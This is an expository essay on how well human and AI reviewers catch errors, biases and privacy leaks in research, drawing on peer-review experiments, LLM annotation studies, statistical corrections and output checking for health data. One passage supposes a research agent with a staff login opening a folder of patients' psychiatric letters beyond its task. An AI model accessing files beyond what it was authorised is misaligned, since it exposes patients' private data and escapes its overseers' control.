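In a trial published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues inserted errors into three papers that had already passed peer review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that all three papers reported randomised trials, and that the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into the papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

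Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. On the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average would have found only about half of the major errors.

Reviewers can also overlook conclusions that the results don't support. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers missed this problem in a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. Missing information is even harder to notice. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

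These catch rates are old and come from medicine. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But the *BMJ* trial involved hundreds of the journal's reviewers doing their usual task, so it's better evidence about peer review than the puzzle experiments are.

When catch rates are low, a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a paper is sound. If a draft contains three major errors and a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each one, she will miss all three about a third of the time.

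This affects how much weight to give some recent reports of success. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of agents to make progress in several scientific fields without giving them any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira report no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far, a much better result than for the two rejected papers, but they estimate that a full review would take months. A computer has verified some of the proofs, so human catch rates matter little for those steps. For the rest, the absence of known errors could mean that the work is good or that its reviewers missed something.

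Another reason a journal's or conference's decision to accept a paper is weak evidence is that other reviewers might have decided differently. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

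### Planted errors and AI reviewers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used the same method to test AI reviewers. Litvak worked with Claude to plant ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors ranged from incorrect statistics to unjustified causal claims. He then gave the papers to general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

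The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 errors. Refine.ink caught 57, and Reviewer3 was last with 30. All the systems together caught 93, because they often missed different errors. Running the same model three times did not catch any additional errors.

The best score, 71%, depends heavily on how difficult Litvak made the test. The models easily caught the errors in his first version, so he replaced them with subtler ones, partly by deleting information from the papers. Because of this, and because nobody gave his papers to human reviewers, the gap between 71% and the *BMJ* reviewers' 30% doesn't show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good.

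All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the most flattering. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it.

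The clinic study's three unreported regressions are an omission of the same kind. The paper describes one regression correctly and says nothing false, so a reviewer has to think of what should be there and notice that it's missing. Peer reviewers identified only a fifth of reporting deficiencies, which suggests that people aren't good at this either. A fixed list of required disclosures would probably help both human and AI reviewers by giving them specific items to look for.

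Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. The other comments could be correct, since the papers surely had faults before Litvak added more, or they could be wrong. An author who spent five minutes checking each comment would need more than four hours per paper. With its reasoning setting turned off, GPT-5.5 made more comments (704) but did not catch more errors (66).

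He also hand-checked only a sample of the planted errors and of the language model's scoring, so a few of the 100 may not be real errors, and differences of a few points between systems mean little. The broad result is more secure because other researchers have found something similar. Litvak cites a study by Chenhao Tan's research group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, in which the best configuration caught 71.6% of them.

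*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which a language model planted 783 errors of five kinds in published papers from AAAI, a major AI conference. The researchers compared a single request for a review with a system that examined each paper in stages, using tools to run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft review.

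| Kind of planted error | Single request | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| How the paper frames its problem and claims | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Design of the evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance compared with earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The staged system caught more errors of every kind, so a catch rate for "AI review" means little unless readers know how people used the model. Both approaches did worst on errors about significance, which take knowledge of other work in the field to catch. The system identified 53% of these errors at the stage devoted to significance, but only 45% appeared in its final review, apparently because it lost some when combining its findings into one document.

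As in Litvak's test, a language model decided which errors the reviews had caught, and no human reviewers attempted the same papers. The test checked each review only for the planted error and did not measure how many of the other criticisms were justified.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

Biswas and colleagues also used the staged system at a real conference, AAAI-26, which had more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper. It gave no scores or recommendations, and it did not replace any human reviewer.

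In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews had higher average ratings than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

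The survey measures people's opinions of the reviews, which can differ from how accurate the reviews were. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Authors favored the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did. An author may know better than anyone whether a criticism is correct, but may also appreciate a long list of suggestions from a reviewer with no power to reject the paper.

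Committee members' answers suggest that human and AI reviewers noticed different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and about 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Yet only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Some of the concerns may have been wrong or too minor to matter, or members may have already made up their minds. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The AI reviews would have improved the conference's decisions only if people acted on the correct concerns.

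### People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

Only Brodeur and colleagues compared all three arrangements on the same errors. Human-only teams found the most major errors, which supports keeping skilled people involved in checking research. But a human check doesn't justify much confidence in a paper, because these teams still missed almost four in five of the known errors with the code, the data and most of a working day. The *BMJ* reviewers, who had only the text, missed about two thirds of the major errors in it.

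Adding ChatGPT to a team did not help in 2024. A current agent might help, but probably not just by saving time. Human-only teams took 82 minutes on average to reproduce the results, so an agent that did this instantly would have freed only about a fifth of their seven hours. To make a large difference, it would have to point out errors that people would otherwise miss, without also flagging many false ones. The AAAI-26 pilot suggests that AI reviews can raise concerns people might otherwise miss, but nobody checked how many were correct.

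AI systems working alone can now rerun most social science code, at least when the materials are complete. They can catch more than half of the planted errors in some sets of papers. They are much less reliable at deciding which faults matter, and their false alarm rate on papers is unknown. Under the break-even formula, a high catch rate alone does not show that acting on their comments would improve a paper.

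None of these experiments tested whether a current agent can find the kind of coding error that the teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment looked for. The obvious test is to give the same faulty studies to human teams, human teams with agents, and agents alone, and count both the errors found and the false alarms. This would need new studies, because Brodeur and colleagues have published descriptions of the errors in theirs.

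Even an agent that passed such a test might miss the bias in the clinic study. A hospital would normally give outside reviewers the labels but not the confidential notes, and nobody can find the bias from the labels alone.

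## Bias errors

A doctor with the clinic notes can find the labelling bias by counting the model's mistakes separately for each drug. Bias can also enter a study at other points.

### How bias enters

The data may leave people out. The 10,000 notes cover only patients who came to an appointment, so anyone who felt too dizzy to travel is missing. Past decisions recorded in the data can also influence new results. In a policing example from University of Edinburgh Usher Institute guidance (2025), AI tools learn from past arrest records, officers act on the tools' output, and the officers' reports become training data for later tools.

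Labels introduce bias when mistakes are more common in one group than another, as they are at the clinic whose doctors write "unsteady".

A literature search can also be one-sided. Suppose ten trials have compared dizziness on the two drugs, and an agent cites only the six that favour the new drug. A reviewer who checks every citation will find six real papers, all summarized correctly. To notice the missing four, she has to run her own search, ideally before she sees the agent's list. Resnik and colleagues warn that AI literature reviews can lead to research questions with biased assumptions, though they base this on argument rather than measurement. They know of no exposed case of AI producing biased research plans, which they attribute mostly to how new this use is.

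Finally, an analyst can choose among many reasonable analyses, and an agent may do so without anyone noticing. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), language models analysed the same data ten times in each of several configurations. Their code was almost always valid, but it could differ from a human analyst's in how it handled missing values and which records it kept. The estimates fell into separate clusters, and the slopes varied in size and direction. Most configurations showed no statistically significant relationship, so some of these slopes may just have varied around zero. But a team that ran the agent once would not know that other runs could have given a different answer.

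### Why reading labels one at a time misses bias

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study very like the clinic example. A researcher wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more allergic reactions than an older drug, and an AI system labels 10,000 health-record notes. In the simulation, the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by 2.7. Yang and Wang compared three imaginary labellers (their results are on a logarithmic scale, converted here to odds):

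| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions on the new drug and 1% on the old one | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions on the new drug and 30% on the old one | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

A reviewer who read 100 labels from each labeller would find about 15 mistakes by the random labeller and six by each of the other two. She would probably reject the random labeller, although its estimate is the closest to the truth. The other two labellers' estimates are further off, in opposite directions, because their mistakes depend on which drug the patient took. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

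Some of the mistakes may not look like mistakes. If a note says that a patient "felt unsteady on the stairs", a doctor could reasonably accept the model's label of "absent" for dizziness, since the patient might have a bad knee. She would have reason to worry only if she learned that the model had missed 400 dizzy patients on the new drug and 100 on the old one, which she can't learn from any single note.

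Yang and Wang chose the mistakes in their simulation, so it shows what can happen, not how often. They also used eight models to relabel the data from two published studies. One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young schoolchildren. The programme's estimated effect on pupils' essays was 0.44 with human graders and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one.

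The other study found that economic news reports on Russian state television were more likely to mention Russian officials alongside good news than bad. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowd workers, who may have made mistakes, but at least one of the two results must be wrong.

### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this problem. "LLM hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of how researchers set up a large language model (LLM), including which model they chose and how they worded the prompt.

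One study gave 18 models 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. It used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the study ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels. It counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from the human labels on whether there was a statistically significant difference, or on the direction of that difference.

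Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they showed none. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where they showed one, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The smallest models did barely better than random labels, which would have led to wrong conclusions about 53% of the time.

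Higher accuracy reduced errors but did not eliminate them. On one task, labels with an accuracy score of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Even when a model correctly detected a difference and its direction, its estimate of the size was off by at least 41% on average.

By choosing among the models and a handful of prompts, dishonest researchers could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences. Choosing only among the seven best models, they could still have produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases. Readers would see only the chosen model and prompt, both of which would look reasonable.

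Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their models and prompts and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis with the next model to be released, so that researchers could not try out prompts on it first. But they also could not check beforehand whether the model can do the task well.

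The false positive rate was around 10% with just 100 human labels and no model, but at least 30% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

The 31% is not a forecast for the clinic study. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a small change in an estimate can change whether it is statistically significant, which counts as a wrong conclusion even if little else has changed. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, although real datasets include these difficult texts, and treated the remaining human labels as correct.

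### Correcting the total with a random sample

People don't have to read every note to remove the bias. They can label a random sample and use it to adjust the result for the whole dataset:

Estimate = mean model label over all notes + mean (human label − model label) over the sample

A label is 1 if dizziness is present and 0 if absent, so the mean model label is the share of patients the model marks as dizzy. The mean difference in the sample estimates how far off that share is.

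Suppose a different model marks 30% of the 10,000 notes as positive for dizziness. A doctor labels a separate random sample of 500 notes. The model wrongly reported dizziness in 40 of them (8%) and missed it in 10 (2%). The mean difference is therefore 2 − 8 = −6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample to another. Here it comes from both the doctor's sample and the model's labels:

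√[(0.10 − 0.06²)/500 + (0.30 × 0.70)/10,000] ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

If the doctor used only her own 500 labels, the standard error would be √(0.24 × 0.76/500), or about 1.9 points. To reach 1.5 points without the model, she would have to label about 850 notes. The model's 10,000 labels have therefore saved her from labeling about 350 more notes, which would take more than 17 hours of reading.

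To compare two drugs, the team has to correct each drug's rate separately. In the original clinic study, the labelled rates are 18% for the old drug and 12% for the new one, and the model misses dizziness in 2% of the old drug's notes and 8% of the new drug's. Adding the average miss rate of five points to both would give 23% and 17%, leaving the false six-point gap unchanged. If the doctor instead labels 250 random notes for each drug, she will find on average five missed cases for the old drug and 20 for the new one. Adding two points to the old drug's rate and eight to the new drug's gives the correct rate of 20% for both.

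The correction also gives a more accurate estimate of the comparison's uncertainty. With the model's labels alone, the six-point gap has a standard error of only 0.7 points, so it looks almost certain to be real. After the correction, the standard error is 2.1 points, which is still smaller than the 3.6 points from the doctor's 500 labels alone.

This method is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name. The general method also works for regression coefficients and makes no assumptions about the model. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

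Adding the model's labels can even make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. For example, if the model mislabeled 30% of the notes, with equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, the standard error in the 500-note example would be about 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the doctor's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the model's labels according to how useful they are, and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone.

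A related method, design-based supervised learning, lets a team sample some notes more heavily than others. The team might give notes from one clinic a one-in-five chance of selection and all other notes a one-in-20 chance. Each difference at that clinic would then count five times, and each one elsewhere would count 20 times. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 social science tasks and found little bias. The confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

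Baumann and colleagues tested this method and another correction. Both greatly reduced false positives, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Some loss is unavoidable. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the hospital team would usually miss a real difference of three points, which might seem easy to detect with the uncorrected labels. The corrections also did worse on average than 1,000 human labels alone, so a team should run a small pilot to check whether the model's labels add anything.

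All of these corrections need a random sample, or at least a known chance of selection for every note. Five hundred notes from the clinic nearest the doctor's office don't meet this requirement. Neither do the 500 on which the model was least confident, unless the other notes also had some chance of selection. The corrections also assume that the human labels are correct, which is harder to ensure.

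### When people disagree about the right label

In some studies there may be no single correct label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts from each. They gave the same texts and instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the researchers' agreement with one another ranged from 0.87 on whether a text contained negative campaigning to −0.02 on whether it used emotive rhetoric.

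On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' average agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a model disagree, nobody should automatically assume the person is right.

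That conclusion is fair for individual texts, although an experienced team might agree more often than these researchers, who did not train together or discuss difficult cases. Their result doesn't remove the need for the correction, because two labellers can agree equally well with a doctor overall and still make their mistakes in different groups of patients, as in Yang and Wang's simulation.

Clearer instructions can settle some of the disagreements. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, their agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The hospital team could, for example, have both the doctor and the model count "unsteady" as dizziness unless the note gives another cause, such as an injured knee.

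Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when no rule settles how to classify some notes. Suppose 1,800 of the 10,000 patients are clearly dizzy and another 600 have ambiguous notes. The rate would be 18% if none of those 600 were dizzy and 24% if all of them were. The team should calculate this range for each drug, because most of the ambiguous notes might concern the new one.

Published studies often report too little for readers to judge the human labels. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of material such as interviews and documents. People verified the AI output in 97% of them. Agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%, so readers can tell little about the quality of the labels from knowing that someone checked them.

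### When people learn the model's bias

A model can also cause errors in human labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions influenced the labels crowd workers chose in a deliberately ambiguous task. The study did not test experts, who might be less influenced.

Seeing the model's labels while she works would undermine the doctor's correction. If she accepted the model's label on half of the cases it missed, she would add only one point to the old drug's rate and four to the new drug's, giving 19% and 16%. The paper would still report a false gap of three points, and the doctor's labels would support it.

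If a doctor labels the notes before seeing the model's answers, those answers can't bias her first labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, annotators made their own first judgement before seeing the model's output. The comparison was useful because the model had found some examples that people had overlooked. But a doctor who reconsiders only the notes on which she and the model disagree won't revisit any mistakes they share.

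Hiding the labels from a reviewer may also fail if she has already worked with the model for a long time. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked psychology students to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in each image. Some students saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system with each one. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

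Students who classified images without recommendations got an average of 0.69 wrong out of the ten for which the system's recommendation was incorrect, while students who saw the recommendations got 2.21 wrong. The students with recommendations rejected most of the bad advice but still made about three times as many errors. In a second experiment, participants later classified images without help, and those who had worked with the biased system kept making its errors.

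*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings reduce this effect. Telling people that the system was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But in the last experiment, people who had the warning and the AI system still made more errors than people who worked alone.

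*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased across several kinds of task. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that simulated AI bias could amplify people's stereotypes, a result that held in several groups of adults.

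These findings don't show that doctors would lose their basic understanding of dizziness. The students had learned the invented disease minutes earlier, while a doctor has years of experience to weigh against the model's labels. She is more at risk on borderline cases. After months of seeing "unsteady" labelled as "absent", she might start reading it that way. The team would do better to take its reference labels from a doctor who has never used the model.

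### Patients with no notes

A random sample of the notes represents only patients who have notes, so however carefully the doctor labels it, she can't use it to estimate how many patients without notes were dizzy.

A reviewer can sometimes find out that patients are missing from the data. The Usher Institute advises researchers to ask whom their data represent and who is missing, and to work with the people affected. Patients might tell the team that they cancel appointments when they feel dizzy. The hospital could also compare its notes with pharmacy records. Suppose 5,500 people collected the new drug but only 5,000 of them have a note, and 1,000 of those 5,000 were dizzy. If none of the missing 500 were dizzy, the rate for the new drug would be about 18%. If all of them were, it would be about 27%. The old drug's rate is 20%, so if none of its patients are missing, the new drug could be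 slightly better or considerably worse.

To narrow that range, the hospital would have to collect new data, for example by telephoning a random sample of the missing patients. A reviewer of the finished paper can't do this, but she can insist that its conclusion apply only to patients who came to appointments.

Underrepresented groups are easier to handle than missing ones. If people over 80 are 15% of those taking the drug but only 5% of those with notes, the team can give their notes more weight. This works only if the over-80s who came to the clinic are similar to those who stayed at home. If dizziness kept the others at home, giving more weight to the healthier patients won't correct the estimate, and the team couldn't detect the problem from the notes.

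## Privacy errors

If the hospital team discovers the labelling bias after publication, it can publish a corrected estimate, but nobody can undo a privacy error. The hospital could delete the quotation about the 91-year-old beekeeper from the paper, but her neighbours would still know what they had read. A reviewer has to stop a leak before it happens, and the last chance to do so depends on how the data get out.

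Information in the clinic notes could leak in four ways. Someone could paste the notes into an outside company's model, or an agent could open them without authorisation. A model trained on the notes could contain parts of them. Outsiders could also work out facts about a patient from published tables. A reviewer who sees only the finished work is too late to stop the pasting or the unauthorised reading, but may still be able to stop the release of a model or a table.

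### Pasting notes into an outside model

Suppose a researcher pastes 50 notes into a public chatbot to see whether it recognizes mentions of dizziness. The company that runs the chatbot has the notes as soon as she sends them. She could ask the company to delete them, but she would have to trust that it did.

Hosseini and colleagues raise a privacy concern about researchers who use AI tools to write applications to ethics boards. Without clear contractual guarantees, a board can't be sure that the AI company won't store the text, train future models on it or let unauthorised people see it. An application may also name the participants' institution or tribal community, which researchers often leave out of the published paper to protect them. Clinic notes contain far more detail. Removing patients' names would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a detail such as a patient's work as a beekeeper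 could still identify them.

Checking a model's answers doesn't keep participants' data private. In the 75 studies that Kempny and colleagues reviewed, people almost always verified the AI output, but by then the model had already received the material. Researchers reported running a model on their own machines in only five studies, and using a web interface or a connection to a model provider in 38. In 34 studies, they didn't fully report how they ran their models, so readers often can't tell where participants' words went (some studies fall into more than one group).

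### An agent that opens too many files

An agent can expose patient notes without anyone deciding to send them. Suppose a hospital gives an agent a staff login and asks it to find out how the database codes missing ages. The agent searches the whole shared drive and opens a folder of psychiatric letters. If it runs on an outside company's model, the text it reads normally goes to that company, so opening the letters also sends them. If the model runs inside the hospital, the letters stay there, but the agent may have copied parts of them into its logs, where more people can read them.

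A reviewer could prevent an agent from sending patients' letters to an outside company by approving each file before the agent opens it, although she might not be able to tell what a file contains from a name like "letters_2019". If she reads the log the next morning, she can find out which patients to notify, but the company already has their letters. If she reads only the draft paper, she might miss the error, because the draft may never mention the folder.

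Ai2 suggests that tests of coding agents should measure whether an agent opens files it isn't authorised to open, as well as whether its code works. Such a test would help a hospital choose an agent, but a good average score wouldn't guarantee that the agent would never open a patient's psychiatric letters without authorisation.

### Patient data inside a trained model

A reviewer has more time to catch privacy errors in a trained model. For example, the hospital might train its own labelling model on the notes and offer it to other hospitals. Someone can inspect the model before it is released, but it is hard to know where to look.

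*Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) uses invented patients to recreate cases from PIONEER, a health data hub in Birmingham, England, where staff caught patient data before release. In one case, a researcher wanted to export figures on a model's performance and saved them with pickle, a standard Python tool. The saved file also contained the table of patients used to train the model, and Python gave no warning of this.

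Another example involved a support vector machine, which sorts cases into groups and keeps some of its training cases as reference points. Anyone who received the model would also have received those patients' data. The values were on a different scale, but a recipient could have converted them back using averages that the researcher had also asked to release. Baragilly and colleagues found unusually large files a useful warning sign, but this model was small. To find the data, a checker had to open a list, a dictionary inside it, the model, and then the right property of the model.

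A language model is harder to inspect than a table of patient records because a reviewer can't open it and read its training text. The model may have memorised a sentence from a patient's note and repeat it only in response to a particular prompt. If a reviewer tries 1,000 prompts and sees no patient data, she has some evidence that the model is safe, but another prompt could still reveal a patient's details.

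### What NIH forbids

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has rules for entering controlled-access human genomic data into AI tools and for models trained on it. Researchers can use this data only with NIH's approval. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that entering the data into a public AI tool violates the agreement that researchers sign.

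NIH also treats a generative model trained on the data, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), as derived from the data. Approved researchers may build such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project ends, although they can apply to renew the project.

NIH said these limits would last until it issued further guidance. In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to reduce leaks from such models without blocking innovation. In December, NIH (2025) proposed revisions to its genomic data policy and a broader policy on which participant data need controlled access. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) includes responses up to 18 March 2026.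 NIH does not appear to have adopted a final policy since then, which would leave the 2025 limits in place.

Grant applications raise a similar problem, because they contain confidential ideas and sometimes unpublished data. In June 2023, NIH barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

These rules all apply at the right moment, because they forbid the upload instead of asking someone to check the AI's output afterward. However, NIH can't monitor every researcher, so the rules still depend on people knowing and following them. The genomic rules also wouldn't cover ordinary clinic notes, so the hospital would need its own rules for those.

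### How output checking works

Human review has the best chance of preventing harm from published tables. Many health datasets are available only in secure research environments, also called trusted research environments, where researchers can analyse data but can't take them away. These environments typically block internet access and downloads (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020, *Understanding output checking*). Before a table leaves, someone checks whether it reveals anything about an individual. This is part of disclosure control, the process of checking and altering results before release so that no one in the data can be identified.

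*The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) describes the process in unusual detail for OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records in England. The researcher first applies disclosure controls to her own results, then fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what she has done to protect patients. Two trained checkers receive the form and can see the files on the secure server. Each checker independently approves a file, approves it subject to changes, or rejects it. All checkers have passed an assessment that includes sample requests.

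The checkers also need the numbers behind each result. A graph of average blood pressure by clinic might look harmless until a checker sees that one of the averages comes from three people.

Other environments are less strict. Green and colleagues found that some statistical organisations checked every output, while others, such as the European Central Bank, checked none and trusted their researchers. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes an environment in which one person, often appointed by the project's chief investigator, approves each release. *The challenges of replication* describes another, which required a second analyst to check all results before export but had no technical means of enforcing this.

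### Small counts and dominant values

The most common rule is a minimum count. If a table shows that two patients at a clinic have epilepsy, each of them can identify the other, and a neighbour may be able to identify both. OpenSAFELY removes counts of seven or fewer. The Czech national system described in *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* suppresses, combines or otherwise alters groups of fewer than ten.

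Data about a large group can also reveal private information if everyone in it shares a trait. If a table shows that all 30 patients in a survey had used illegal drugs, anyone who knows that a colleague took part learns that he had used them. Checkers therefore look for categories that contain all or none of a group. They have to use judgement, because some zeros, such as the number of pregnant men, are harmless.

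Dominance rules apply to totals and averages in which one or two people account for most of the value. Suppose a table gives the total treatment cost for 12 patients as $245,000. One patient's treatment cost $200,000, another's cost $30,000, and the other ten cost $15,000 together. The second patient can subtract her own bill and conclude that nobody else's was more than $215,000. If she knows that one patient had far more treatment than the rest, she can estimate his bill to within 8%.

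Under the p% rule, a total is safe only if all contributors except the top two together contribute at least p% of the largest value. With p set at 10, the other ten patients would need to contribute $20,000. They contribute only $15,000, so the table fails even though it has enough patients. Green and colleagues note that a checker can hardly ever spot dominance from the output alone, and that researchers often ignore it. A computer with access to the individual values can test for it immediately.

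Regression results are usually safer. A coefficient that estimates how much more often patients on one drug get dizzy combines everyone's data, so it is very hard to recover one person's data from it. The clinic study's main result would probably need less checking than the table describing its patients.

### Differencing

Two tables that are each safe to publish can together reveal private information about a patient. Suppose the hospital team publishes a table of the 41 patients on the new drug at one small clinic, 12 of whom have a history of depression. A second table leaves out patients over 90, perhaps because a peer reviewer asked whether the oldest patients affected the results. It shows 40 patients, 11 of them with a history of depression, so a reader can work out that the clinic's one patient over 90 on the drug has that history.

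| | Patients | With depression | Without depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 41 | 12 | 29 |
| Without the over-90s | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every number in the two published tables is above ten, so neither table looks unsafe alone. But subtracting one table from the other shows that the clinic has one patient over 90 on the new drug and that this patient has had depression. Anyone who knows that the beekeeper takes the drug and is the clinic's only patient of that age can work out that she has had depression.

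This kind of comparison is called differencing. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service tells researchers to check for it when a request contains more than one table (HBS, 2026). This check would catch the depression tables if the team submitted them together. If the second came six months later, a checker would have to remember the first or look it up.

Green and colleagues call the problem unsolvable in theory, because a table can be combined with any other past or future release. Even a limited search grows quickly. Comparing a new table with each of 1,000 earlier ones takes 1,000 comparisons, but comparing it with every pair of them takes 499,500. Research agents could make this worse, since an agent that tries slightly different exclusions can produce hundreds of overlapping tables overnight.

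OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* recommends that researchers round all counts because a growing number of projects overlap. Rounded to the nearest five, both depression tables would show 40 patients and 10 cases, which would hide the difference between them.

Small details of these rules can affect privacy. OpenSAFELY used to remove counts of five or fewer, then round the rest to the nearest five. A published 5 therefore had to represent a 6 or a 7, because counts of 3, 4 and 5 had already been removed. Raising the limit to seven closed this gap.

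Rounding can still fail. If the true depression counts had been 13 and 12, the tables would have shown 15 and 10. A neighbour who knew that the beekeeper was the only patient left out would learn from the change in the count that she had had depression.

### Semi-automated checking

DARE UK's *SACRO* notes that having two experts check each output is expensive and can delay research. SACRO (semi-automated checking of research outputs) is a set of free tools that does part of this checking. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* that a researcher adds "acro" before her usual command for a table or regression. The software then produces the result and tests it for small counts, dominance and other problems, and it can hide unsafe cells.

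If a result fails, the researcher can change it or ask for an exception and give a reason. A human checker then sees the result, the tests it failed and the reason, and decides whether to release the result. Preen and colleagues want checkers to spend less time on routine counts and more on difficult cases. They stress that a pass means only that the output has met a minimum standard.

With its default settings, the software would pass both depression tables. It doesn't compare tables, partly because it tests each result as the researcher produces it. Environments also often lack clear rules about which earlier results to compare. A checker who sees two passes may therefore have less reason to look for the problem the software can't find.

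### How often checkers miss something

No one seems to have published measurements of how often output checkers miss an unsafe result, wrongly reject a safe one, or disagree with each other. Baragilly and colleagues searched the medical literature in September 2024 and found only one publication that directly addressed data leaving secure environments, and no systematic review that quantified the risk.

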